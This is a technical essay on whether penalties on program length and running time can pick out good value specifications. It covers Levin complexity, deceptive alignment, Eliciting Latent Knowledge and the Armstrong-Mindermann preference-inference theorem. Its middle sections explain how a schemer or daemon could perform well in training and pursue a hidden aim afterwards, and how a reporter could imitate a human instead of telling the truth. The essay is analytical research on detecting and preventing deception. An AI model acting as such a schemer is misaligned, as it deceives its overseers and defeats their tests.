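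Both priors can predict the next symbol of a sequence. Suppose a learner sees N's verdicts one at a time and, before each one, guesses whichever verdict has the higher probability under S_Kt. When a guess is wrong, the correct verdict had at most half of the remaining probability, so the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at no more than 1 and can't end below 2^−2,030, because N's program contributes that much. The learner therefore makes at most 2,030 mistakes in 1,048,576 guesses, or about 0.2%. The general theorem in Filan and colleagues' paper limits the number of mistakes to a multiple of log n on any sequence whose first n symbols a program can compute in polynomial time (a fixed power of n).

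This guarantee is strong for a forecaster but less reassuring to someone whose agent will search the learner's verdicts for a loophole. The bound doesn't determine which verdicts the learner gets wrong, and one mistake may give the agent a loophole. The bound also depends on somebody revealing the correct verdict after every guess.

People don't always apply their own rules consistently, so a realistic sequence of verdicts would contain some random errors. The guarantee for S_Kt extends to random sequences if a polynomial-time program can estimate their probabilities to within a constant factor. If the best possible predictor, which knows these probabilities, has an expected loss of L after n steps, S_Kt's expected loss is higher by at most 2D + 2√(LD), where D grows like log n. Filan and colleagues could not prove this for Schmidhuber's original prior and suspect it is false. A program that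 reproduces noisy data has to contain the noise, and his prior penalizes those bits twice.

An earlier method by Vovk can run in polynomial time, but it requires choosing limits on program length and running time in advance, and it fails on data outside those limits. S_Kt needs no such limits, but it takes extremely long to compute. Approximating Schmidhuber's prior takes time exponential in the length of the string, while the paper's method for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time. The difference comes from the programs that a search has not yet reached. After k phases, these can contribute at most 2^−k to Schmidhuber's prior, but the bound for S_Kt is only about 2/k. To be sure of an S_Kt probability as small as 2^−2,030, the search would therefore need around 2^2,030 phases, each taking more than twice as long as the last.

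Neither prior can be approximated in polynomial time, and the same holds for any predictor that makes few mistakes on every sequence computable in polynomial time. If such a predictor ran in polynomial time, a program could compute its prediction at each step and output the opposite. The resulting sequence would also be computable in polynomial time, but the predictor would be wrong at every step. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a version restricted to programs of a fixed length, which avoids the endless list of programs and phases. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* makes universal search more practical by reusing solutions to earlier tasks in later searches.

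### A harsher charge and memorised verdicts

Since Kt barely affects the ranking, a designer might try penalizing computation time more heavily. Under KT complexity, each step counts as much as one bit of program length. The result depends on which running time we count.

First, suppose we count the time to print the whole table. N's program then has a score of 2,000 + 2^30, or more than a billion. The program that copies out the stored table scores 2^20 for its length and 2^20 for its time. Its total is 2,097,152, about 500 times smaller. The same program works for G and L. Its score is even lower than that of P's own program, which is 2,097,352. All four tables therefore get essentially the same score, as does a table of random verdicts.

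Every table of this length scores at least 2^20, because writing the verdicts takes that many steps. None scores much higher, because the verdicts can always be copied. Any rule that needs two or more steps per case therefore scores higher than memorisation. The measure then doesn't reflect the considerations behind the verdicts.

Complexity theorists usually define KT differently. They count the time a program needs to produce any single requested bit of the string, and let the program look up stored data without reading all of it. The total for N is then 2,000 bits plus 1,024 steps, far less than the total for storing a million verdicts.

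| Table | Kt | KT, timing the whole table | KT, timing one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, the natural rule | 2,030 | about 2,097,152 | 3,024 |
| P, the short proxy | 221 | about 2,097,152 | 202 |
| G, N with 100 arbitrary exceptions | about 3,505 | about 2,097,152 | about 4,500 to 5,030 |
| L, N with one loophole | about 2,050 | about 2,097,152 | about 3,045 |
| Random table | about 1,048,596 | about 2,097,152 | about 1,048,600 |

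(G's last score is a range because storing the exceptions compactly makes them slower to look up.)

If only the time to produce one verdict is counted, the rule again has lower Levin complexity than the memorised table, unless it needs more than about a million steps per case. Memorising can still give lower complexity for part of the table. If a long safety analysis takes 2^40 steps in each of 50 rare cases, storing those 50 verdicts adds far less complexity than keeping the analysis. The program with the lowest complexity would then use a quick rule for the easy cases and a memorised list for the hard ones.

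The memorised verdicts are as good as the analysis that produced them as long as the list of cases is complete. But when the engineers add a twenty-first fact, such as whether a newly built power line is in service, the number of cases doubles. The memorised verdicts do not cover the new cases, though the safety analysis may still apply to them.

### Specifications that are short to state and costly to run

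Running time matters most for specifications that describe how to work out what is good instead of stating it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives a precise goal of this kind. Christiano believes it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, but he doesn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

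*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarises the construction in two steps. The first defines a mathematical model of one person's brain, and the second defines an environment in which this brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) the brain arrives at. The post compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), a number that is easy to define but very hard to compute.

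Suppose that working out all the verdicts this way takes 2^80 steps, or about 38 million years at a billion steps per second. Kt adds only 80 bits for this running time, the length of ten characters of plain text. KT, timing the whole table, adds about 10^24. But the table's KT is only about 2,097,152, because some program stores the verdicts and copies them out. Nobody could write that program without doing the computation first, but it still counts because both measures take the minimum over all programs, including those that nobody has any way to find.

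The figure of 2^80 is far too low for Christiano's proposal. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of it, one participant explains that the imagined person has unlimited computing power. Another says the brain model comes from a brute-force search for a model that explains a set of brain scans. If the model takes a million bits, the search may have to try about 2^1,000,000 candidates, which adds a million bits to Kt, as much as writing out the model in full would. The time term in Kt is therefore small only for computations that somebody could actually run.

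One defence of the proposal in the same discussion is that the AI only has to reason about the definition's likely result, not run it. People reason this way when they say that centuries of reflection would probably not lead anyone to endorse torture. Another participant replied that the AI might have to run the definition in practice, and "might eat the universe" to get enough computing power. It would do this before it knew what it was supposed to value, so it would not yet have a goal that gave it a reason to spare anyone.

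In a more precise objection, the definition contains a cryptographic hash of the brain scans instead of the scans themselves. A hash is a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition would first search for the scans that match the hash and then continue as before. If the hash is long enough to identify the scans, the new definition specifies the same goal. But an AI that can't break the hash could no longer tell from the formal definition alone that torture is probably bad.

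Both definitions produce the same verdict table, so scoring the table can't reveal this difference. A designer would have to score the particular program that the agent receives. Suppose the scans take a billion bits and can't be compressed. The hash must then also have about a billion bits, or it would match more than one possible set of scans. The two definitions are about equally long, but searching through 2^1,000,000,000 possible scans adds another billion bits to the second definition's Kt score. So penalizing computation time helps distinguish the definitions here, if the penalty applies to the program and not to the table.

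### Should slow rules lose marks?

The argument for penalizing computation time is that a rule nobody can run can't guide decisions. An engineer who has to approve a software change this afternoon can't wait 38 million years for a verdict, and an auditor can't test a rule that never returns one. Approximation doesn't easily solve this. *My plan for solving value loading is* points out that exact predictions of a very long deliberation may be infeasible, and that it is hard to say what would make an approximate prediction valid. Some researchers also hope that time pressure would leave a program no spare computation for pursuing hidden aims.

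An objection to penalising computation time is that good judgement can be slow. Christiano's imagined person spends centuries on the question because a quick answer might be wrong, and the engineers do a safety analysis because the quick formula is unreliable in rare cases. A time penalty favours the quick answer in both examples, whether or not it is correct.

A deadline serves the practical purpose better than a penalty on computation time. If the operator needs each verdict within a second, and the computer performs a billion steps per second, N meets the deadline because it takes only 1,024 steps. P is 512 times faster, but the operator has no reason to give it a better score because the extra speed has no benefit. A cap makes scores jump at the limit, which made it unattractive as a general measure of complexity. The jump is appropriate here because a verdict that arrives after the decision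 is useless.

For an indirect specification, however, the deadline can change the verdict. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano's construction replaces the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the simulation, and doubts that anyone has good intuitions about how long that should be. The post allows that the simulated person's views might settle in the long run. If they don't, a thousand years of reflection could produce different values than a hundred. Kt adds only about 3.3 bits for the longer reflection, so someone would still have to choose between the two lengths on other grounds.

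## Whether time penalties screen out programs with hidden aims

Alignment researchers have looked to time penalties mostly as a way to deal with aims that nobody wrote down. Training a neural network searches a vast number of possible programs and stops at one that scores well on the training cases. If that program has an aim, the aim is not written as a rule that an auditor could read, so engineers can only check how the program behaves.

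Training on the power grid might produce a program that gives the natural rule's verdicts during testing and serves another aim afterwards. This program is in effect a gerrymandered specification, made up of N and a block of exceptions in the cases nobody tests. The exceptions add little to the description length. If one of the recorded facts reveals whether testing is over, a few bits describe them all, as they did for the sweeping exception about altered safety thresholds.

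A preference for short programs could even favour a program with a hidden aim. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that, for a hard enough task, the shortest program that does well may be a general optimiser with a very simple aim, because a short optimiser can make use of a great deal of computation. Doing well in training may serve almost any such aim if it lets the program act on the aim later. Most simple aims differ from the one the engineers intended, so the program may do well in training in order to pursue a different aim afterwards. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment, and adds that the argument does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning.

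### The conjecture about fast programs

A program with hidden aims has to do extra work. *Open question* (Christiano, 2018) asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be an optimiser with aims of its own, which Christiano calls a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates, so a small circuit can't do much work. Christiano suspected that the answer was no. A circuit might predict somebody's behaviour well only because it first reasons about whether good predictions serve its aims, and concludes that they do. A smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just make the predictions. It would predict just as well, and it could never later conclude that good predictions don't serve its aims.

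This argument doesn't depend on what the aims are or how the reasoning works, which is its strength. Some part of the circuit makes the useful predictions, and the smallest circuit is no larger than any circuit made by keeping that part and removing the rest.

This is difficult to prove. Christiano pointed out that a circuit containing a daemon may be cryptographically scrambled, and then no efficient procedure can trim it to a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. A proof would therefore have to show that a smaller circuit exists without constructing it. He also doubted that the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity. He hoped mainly that work on it would produce useful concepts.

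Circuit size penalises computation much more heavily than the formal speed prior does. Under the speed prior, as *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) notes, doubling a program's running time adds only the same penalty as one more bit of length, which makes it harder to argue that no daemon survives. In an invented example, two programs share a large store of facts about the engineers. The first also stores N's 2,000-bit rule and applies it. The second stores a 50-bit aim of its own and works out, for each case, which verdict the engineers will reward. The second program is 1,950 bits shorter, so under Levin complexity it wins unless it takes more than 2^1,950 times as long. If each step were penalised as much as a bit, it would lose if it needed more than 1,950 extra steps per case. The conjecture therefore needs a heavier penalty on computation than the speed prior's, such as circuit size.

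### Reporting what a model knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a time penalty for a more specific problem. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the forecasts, and the system carries out the actions whose forecast looks best to them. Some actions would leave the camera showing a diamond that is no longer there. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent that the camera is wrong, but people can't tell this from the picture. The designers therefore add a reporter, a second component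 that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The designers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two different reporters do equally well on these cases. One, a direct translator, converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The two reporters disagree only when the person would be mistaken, which is when the designers need the reporter most. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

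A value specification also depends on honest reports. The verdict table for the power grid takes twenty facts as given, and N can't give the right verdict if the record states that supply met demand when it didn't.

A time penalty favours the human simulator over the translator if the predictor is detailed enough. The translator seems faster because it can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to work through a person's whole model of the situation to answer even one question. But suppose the predictor stores what is at every position in a vault, and the question is where the diamond is. The translator then has to search through the positions. A vault ten metres on each side has 10^9 positions at a resolution of one centimetre and 10^12 at one millimetre, while simulating a person takes the same amount of work at either resolution.

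*Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) explains why Christiano and colleagues still found this approach more promising than their earlier ones. No real reporter has time for perfect inference, so its accuracy depends on how much computation it can use. The translator starts from work the predictor has already done, so it may gain more accuracy from each additional step. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a training set on which this advantage is large enough for the time penalty to favor the translator.

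Hubinger thinks the argument is fragile. It requires training cases on which simulating a person is too hard to get right every time. The translator must also score better than every other way of answering the questions, not just the human simulator. A strong enough time penalty favours a lookup table of memorised answers, so the designers need a penalty on length as well. That penalty may again favour the human simulator over the translator, because the translator's length can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on the person.

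Christiano and colleagues also discuss checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. Giving false but consistent answers might take more computation than telling the truth. But they suspect that the computation needed to keep false answers consistent depends mostly on the human model, so with a large enough predictor, telling the truth would again take more. They call this argument far from watertight, and conclude that penalties on computation give the translator a meaningful advantage but do not solve the problem on their own.

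### When the smallest circuit is a search

Hubinger's 2019 post argues against the conjecture itself. It starts with a set of tasks, each with its own states, actions and rewards. One task might be to classify a picture using a given collection of labelled examples. Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit with a good enough average score across the whole set first searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it. He also assumes that the search finds a deceptive policy on at least one task.

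The tasks can then be combined into one. The combined task starts in a state from a randomly chosen member of the set, and no action leads from one member to another. If there are m equally likely tasks and Jᵢ(π) is the expected reward of circuit π on task i, the expected reward on the combined task is

J(π) = (J₁(π) + J₂(π) + … + Jₘ(π)) / m,

which is the average over the set. A circuit therefore scores well enough on the combined task exactly when it scores well enough on the set. The smallest such circuit is the same in both cases, and it runs a deceptive policy whenever it starts in the bad task. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

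A commenter on the post pointed out that the proof applies to any kind of misbehavior, not just deception, and does not need the circuit to be a search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, the smallest circuit for some single task does too. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but said the search gives a plausible reason to expect misbehavior on one of the tasks. The case against the conjecture therefore rests on the two assumptions.

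Another commenter doubted the first, arguing that people use machine learning to recognise pictures because they can't write the program directly, whereas the smallest circuit is chosen from all possible circuits, including those nobody knows how to write. If minimising size removes unnecessary reasoning about aims, it should also replace an unnecessary search with its result.

Hubinger replied that a table of stored answers grows with the number of tasks. If each of a million tasks needs its own 1,000-bit answer, the table takes a billion bits, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. For a large enough set of such functions, he would be surprised if anything were much faster than gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The commenter accepted that a table would do worse on an infinite set but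 still expected well-chosen shortcuts to beat a general search. Whether they do seems to be an open question for most tasks that people care about, so Hubinger's argument shows that the conjecture isn't guaranteed to hold, but not that it usually fails.

### The forwarding problem

If the smallest or fastest program contains a search, a time penalty on the whole program does not carry over to what the search finds. Hubinger calls this the problem of forwarding the guarantee.

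Suppose a program tries a million candidates, runs each for 1,000 steps, and then uses the best one for another 1,000 steps. This takes about a billion steps. Finding a candidate that runs twice as fast would save 500 steps in the final use, or 0.00005% of the total. Examining fewer candidates would save much more. A fast search therefore stops at the first candidate that does well enough, which is likely to be short and easy to reach. Universal search behaves this way on the power grid, where it would find the proxy P long before N if both passed the same tests. So a time penalty on the whole program makes its inner search select mostly for simplicity, which was the original reason for worrying about deceptive programs.

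A penalty would solve this problem if the programs that do well under it contained searches that apply the same penalty. One proposal is to forbid a circuit from sending a gate's output to more than one place. The parts of the circuit that handle different tasks could then share no intermediate results. If one part were larger than necessary, the whole circuit would be too, so minimising the whole would minimise every part. But the circuit would have to recompute any result it needs more than once. A calculation with twenty stages, each of which uses the previous result twice, would need 2^19 copies of the first stage.

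In his 2022 post, Hubinger allows that forwarding may not be a weakness of speed priors alone, since the simplest search need not use the same measure of simplicity as the process that selected it. This is a fair defence of time penalties when they are compared with length penalties, but it does not restore the guarantee.

### Average and maximum running time

When a program takes longer on some inputs than on others, designers also have to decide whether to penalise its average running time or its longest. They don't face this choice with circuits, because every gate in a circuit operates on every input.

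Suppose a grid program needs a million steps for the hardest 1% of cases and 1,000 steps for the rest. Its maximum is a million steps and its average is 10,990. If the program adds 1,000 steps of reasoning about some other aim to each easy case, the maximum doesn't change, but the average rises by 9%. Under a penalty on the maximum, the program could use up to a million steps on every easy case without being penalized more, so a penalty on the average fits the conjecture better.

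A penalty on the average number of steps most strongly discourages long analysis of the rare, difficult cases, which may be the ones where careful analysis prevents a disaster. Replacing that analysis with a 1,000-step shortcut would reduce the average by about 91%. The designers can protect the analysis only if their training score reflects how much those cases matter.

Both versions also assume that the program starts afresh on each case. If it can store conclusions between cases, it can work out once what its trainers reward and look up the answer afterwards. A billion steps of reasoning spread over a million cases add only 1,000 steps to each.

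### Weighing simplicity against speed

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) defends a combined penalty on length and running time by comparing three programs that plan in the same way. An honest program stores an aim close to the one that training rewards. A second program stores this aim and a different one, and tests which to pursue. It is longer and slower than the honest program, so any combination of the two penalties rejects it. The third program stores only a simple aim of its own and works out the rewarded aim each time. It is shorter but slower than the honest program, so whether the penalty rejects it depends on how many bits of length each step counts for.

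According to the post, storing a fact is usually more efficient than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates before finding the right one. The post's evidence is that chess programs on a fixed computing budget have improved steadily as people found better heuristics, and that matching a few years of this progress with hardware alone takes an exponential increase in computing power. This supports the general point that stored knowledge saves a lot of searching, but it doesn't establish how neural network training trades stored knowledge against search.

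The comparison also treats an aim as separate from the planning that serves it. A commenter objected that nobody knows how to train a planner without aims built into it. The author replied that an aim spread across many heuristics would take up even more space, which would strengthen the argument. The post addresses only how simplicity and speed affect the final choice of program, not the case where a program acquires the wrong aim early in training and keeps it.

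In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith tries to estimate the two effects. He defines a schemer as a model that does well in training as a way of gaining power later. Many different aims would lead a schemer to do well, so it has the advantage that training can settle on a simple one. But it also has to do extra reasoning, including working out that it should do well and repeatedly checking whether this is still the best course, which puts it at a disadvantage.

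Carlsmith imagines a network that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to do well takes at least ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task. He also assumes that a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) needs at most a millionth of them, or 0.0001%, to represent a concept such as honesty. The fraction of computation lost is then a thousand times the fraction of parameters saved, and he concludes that speed probably matters more than simplicity.

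The two percentages measure different things, though, and the calculation doesn't show that training favors saving 1% of a network's computation as strongly as saving 1% of its parameters. If parameters mattered a thousand times more, the two effects would cancel. Carlsmith would find it strange for training to favor simplicity that strongly without some further reason, but he calls the calculation initial and hazy. It doesn't clearly apply to models that have memory or can do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task. Storing the conclusion to save time would also use some of the space the simpler aim saved.

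Carlsmith adds that both effects may be too small to matter. Incidental choices, such as when the engineers stop training or how much room they give the model to write out its reasoning, could easily outweigh differences of 0.1% or less. A time penalty can select against hidden aims only if training is sensitive to the extra time they take. He suggests deliberately making hidden aims a greater disadvantage, by putting models under more time pressure or making tests harder to recognise, as long as this doesn't make the models much less useful.

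### Networks with a fixed running time

A more basic objection to all of these comparisons is that an ordinary neural network takes the same time whatever it computes, because it passes every input through the same layers. Training adjusts the parameters but not the number of layers, and it does not reward finishing early. One commenter on Hubinger's 2022 post argued that priors over programs are almost always a poor guide to large networks, and that the most important factor is how likely a network is to compute a function when its parameters are set at random, as they are at the start of training. Training may never produce a fast program that is very improbable under such random settings.

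A fixed budget can still make computation scarce. If a network needs all its layers to do a task well, using some of them for something else will lower its score. Carlsmith's estimate can rest on this alone, without assuming that training prefers speed for its own sake. The argument fails when a network has layers to spare.

The designers can also control the time budget. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes giving a network only a few passes over each input at first, and adding more until it performs well. Training then searches for the simplest program that can do the task in the time available. The third program, which works out the rewarded aim each time, should not have enough time to compete. This method penalises the maximum running time, so a program may still have time left over on easy inputs.

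A tight time budget may produce worse models. In a pattern called double descent, a network's errors on new data first fall as the network grows, then rise until it is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, then fall again. If size is used as the measure of speed, the fastest network that fits the data is the smallest one that does, which is near the peak in errors. Hubinger suggests penalising depth, the number of successive layers, instead, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. The commenter made the related point that double descent experiments vary a network's width, which hardly affects its running time.

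Fast programs can also fail on new cases simply because they skip checks that the training examples didn't require. Hubinger imagines training a program to simulate spheres bouncing in a box, using examples in which they mostly collide with close neighbours. A short program would check every pair of spheres for collisions, while a fast one would check only neighbours and fail once the spheres began to mix. More varied examples would correct this, but designers who could supply examples of every important situation would have less need for a prior.

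The objection about fixed running time is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each additional word requires another pass through the network, so penalizing the length of the text also penalizes running time, and designers can apply the penalty to the average length. This does not penalize the computation within each pass. It may also conflict with another of Carlsmith's suggestions, making models plan in writing that people can read, because a shorter text gives an auditor less to examine.

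## Whether any simplicity measure can recover a person's real preferences

A designer who can't write down what people value could try to infer it from what they do, using inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and learns to act so as to get a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. The designer could then use that function as a value specification.

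Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. Doubling every reward changes nothing, for example. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a less obvious family. For any function h of the state, the reward

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) T(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

explains the same choices as r, where T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′, and β is the weight a person gives to the next period. The new reward pays the person for arriving in a state and charges the same amount for leaving it, so the payments cancel out. This ambiguity does limited harm. All the rewards in the family recommend the same actions in that environment, and an observer can narrow the family down by watching a rational person in other environments.

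People make errors, and many of these are systematic. A common method of inferring preferences assumes that a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Occasional mistakes then average out, but someone who makes the same mistake every day appears to want the result.

The observer therefore has to infer both what a person wants and how the person pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann ask in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) whether favoring simple explanations can separate the two. They prove that absurd explanations are always among the simplest, and argue that the explanation people would accept is probably more complex.

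### Planner-reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour as a policy π, which gives the person's action in every state. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy and captures all of the person's rationality, biases and forgetfulness. The planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. The observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more data can't help.

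Suppose, for example, that a grid operator sees either normal readings or an alarm, and can either run the supply or stop it. She runs it in both cases. Suppose she actually wants the supply to stop during an alarm, but has heard so many false alarms that she treats every reading as normal.

If we ignore ties and the size of the rewards, a reward function only ranks the two actions in each of the two states, so there are four reward functions. There are also four policies. A planner assigns one policy to each reward function, which makes 4^4 = 256 planners and 1,024 planner-reward pairs. Only 256 of these pairs produce the operator's policy, and each reward function appears in exactly 64 of them. An observer who initially considered all pairs equally likely therefore learns nothing from her policy about what she wants.

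The same problem arises with any number of states and actions. For every reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and still produces the observed policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an assistant could do without knowing the reward function. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible total reward. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

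Results of this kind usually disappear once we assume that simple explanations are more likely than complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this assumption isn't enough here, using three degenerate pairs that can explain any policy π:

- The indifferent planner p_π produces π whatever the reward is, and its reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward R_π is 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for every other action.
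- The anti-greedy planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward is −R_π.

The negative of a planner p, written −p, reverses the sign of the reward and then does what p would do, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Negating both the planner and the reward therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged, since (−p)(−R) = p(R). The operator's true pair also has a negative, which brings the number of explanations of her behaviour to five.

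| Explanation | Planner | Reward when normal (run, stop) | Reward during an alarm (run, stop) | What an assistant maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pair | Does what is best in the normal state | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Run when normal, stop during an alarm |
| Indifferent | Always runs | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Takes the highest reward | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Always run |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the lowest reward | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Always stop |
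| Negative of the true pair | Does what is worst in the normal state | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Stop when normal, run during an alarm |

All five predict that the operator will always run the supply. They differ only in what an assistant should do for her.

### Why the degenerate pairs are simple

A short program can turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. It applies the planner to the reward to get the policy π. For the indifferent pair, it combines a zero reward with a planner that ignores its input and returns π. For the greedy pair, it turns π into the reward R_π and combines it with a planner that compares the available actions. Two sign changes turn the greedy pair into the anti-greedy pair.

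Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if each of these three conversions, and the double negation of any pair, adds at most c bits to the pair's Kolmogorov complexity.

For the proof, let m be the complexity of the simplest pair compatible with π. Converting this pair into the indifferent pair adds at most c bits, so the indifferent pair has a complexity of at most m + c. Its complexity is also at least m, because it is compatible with π. The same argument works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. If m is 2,000 bits and c is 50 (both invented figures), all three pairs have complexities between 2,000 and 2,050 bits.

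The condition on the language is necessary because, as with "grue", a contrived language can favour any answer. Such a language could encode the true pair as a single 0 and every other pair as an extremely long string. But adding a short name for the true pair to an ordinary language doesn't help much, because the conversions can use that name too, which makes the degenerate pairs short as well.

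Negating a pair adds at most c bits of complexity. Negating it again gives back the original, so the first negation can't remove more than c bits either, or the second would add more than c. A person's true pair and the pair with the opposite reward therefore differ in complexity by at most c bits, however complicated the person is.

A difference of c bits can still matter. A prior that gives each planner-reward pair a weight of 2^−K, where K is its complexity, favours a pair that is ten bits shorter by about 1,000 to 1. However, nothing ensures that the true pair is the shorter one. Suppose an operator always chooses the action that leads to the fewest outages. We can describe her as maximising the negative of the number of outages, or as minimising the number of outages. The second description has no minus sign, so it is shorter if "maximise" and "minimise" take equally many bits. But it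 pairs a reward for every outage with a planner that always chooses the action with the lowest reward, which implies that she wants outages and always acts against that preference.

### Whether the true pair is more complex

The theorem places the degenerate pairs near the minimum but doesn't locate the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is probably well above the minimum, because it has to contain precise information about a person's biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences has to specify how large this bias is for each product, whereas the indifferent and greedy pairs imply that nobody ever makes a mistake.

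A person's behaviour may not contain the information needed to separate their wants from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people disagree about which choices are rational in well-known gambling puzzles. Some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Even the order of questions affects how people describe their own values. Any particular division into wants and mistakes therefore reflects choices by whoever makes it, and recording those choices takes extra bits. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to make the division, without success.

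Armstrong and Mindermann state the conclusion as a conjecture, but they tried to prove more in an earlier version. In the NeurIPS reviews (2018), one reviewer objected that this proof assumed the extra information was complex even given the policy, and that it used a constant that might be very large. The reviewer found their explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

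A critic on an online forum argued in 2019 that the conjecture might be false. The true pair is certainly complex, but so is the behaviour it has to explain. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might work by representing what the person wants and how they pursue it. In that case the true pair would be the simplest one, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would contain it. The theorem does not rule this out. The true pair contains more information than the behaviour does, but specifying it would add no length if the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the division into wants and mistakes.

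One of the paper's authors replied that the person's biases would then have to follow from the behaviour by some simple rule, and that nobody has found one. For example, the grid operator's wish to stop the supply during an alarm never affects what she does, so a program that includes it is longer than one that just outputs "always run". A fuller policy would include her answers to questions about alarms, and her wish might be part of the shortest explanation of those answers. But this only helps if people's wishes show up somewhere in their behaviour.

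The critic also argued that the theorem proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. One degenerate explanation has empty initial conditions and a law stating that exactly the observed events happen. That explanation is at most slightly longer than the simplest one, so the same argument should show that Occam's razor can't find the laws of physics.

One answer is that physicists mostly need predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers two theories that will always predict the same data. Their relative probability never changes, but it doesn't matter in practice because scientists can use either theory. The operator's five explanations also predict the same behaviour, but an assistant that acts on the wrong one may run the supply during an alarm.

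The critic replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, such as whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. A law that only lists the events that happened implies the same outcome under any conditions. This is a fair point, but another participant noted that the history of the world shows the same laws acting on many different conditions, whereas a person's behaviour shows one planner acting on one reward, and we never see that planner with a different reward. We can therefore use experiments to detect a bad division between laws and conditions, but not one between planner and reward.

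The critic's strongest evidence comes from ordinary life. Suppose someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives only where others can see, and doesn't check whether the money helps. We could explain this by a sincere concern and a long list of biases, or by a desire to appear generous. Most people prefer the second explanation, at least partly because it is simpler. So simplicity seems to be evidence about what people want. But even if the true pair is the simplest, it is simpler than its negative by at most c bits, and the outage example shows that when the difference is that small, a minus sign can determine which of the two is simpler.

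### Counting computation time

The greedy pair is short, but it wastes computing time. To choose an action, the planner computes the reward of every possible action, running the whole policy again each time. A measure that counts running time might therefore reject the pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann examine this possibility in an appendix. They score a planner-reward pair by adding the lengths of the planner's and reward's programs to either the logarithm of the time it takes to run the planner on the reward (Kt) or the time itself (KT).

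Suppose a policy has a 2,000-bit program that takes 1,024 steps per decision, and the person has 1,000 possible actions. If we time one decision and ignore small overheads, the scores are as follows.

| Pair | Kt | KT |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 2,010 | 3,024 |
| Greedy, running the policy for every action | about 2,020 | about 1,026,000 |
| Greedy, with the shortcut described below | about 2,010 | about 3,024 |

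The indifferent pair scores well under both measures. Its planner doesn't use the reward, so the pair takes hardly more time or space than the policy itself. No compatible pair can score much better, because running its planner on its reward is one way to compute the policy.

Kt barely penalises the greedy pair for its repeated computations, but KT penalises it heavily. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this penalty by letting the planner read the reward function's source code. They write the reward R_π in a standard form, as "run the policy on this state, and return 1 if it chooses this action and 0 otherwise". They also modify the greedy planner to check first whether the reward's code has this form. If it does, the planner extracts the policy, runs it once, and takes the action it gives. Otherwise, it compares all the actions as before.

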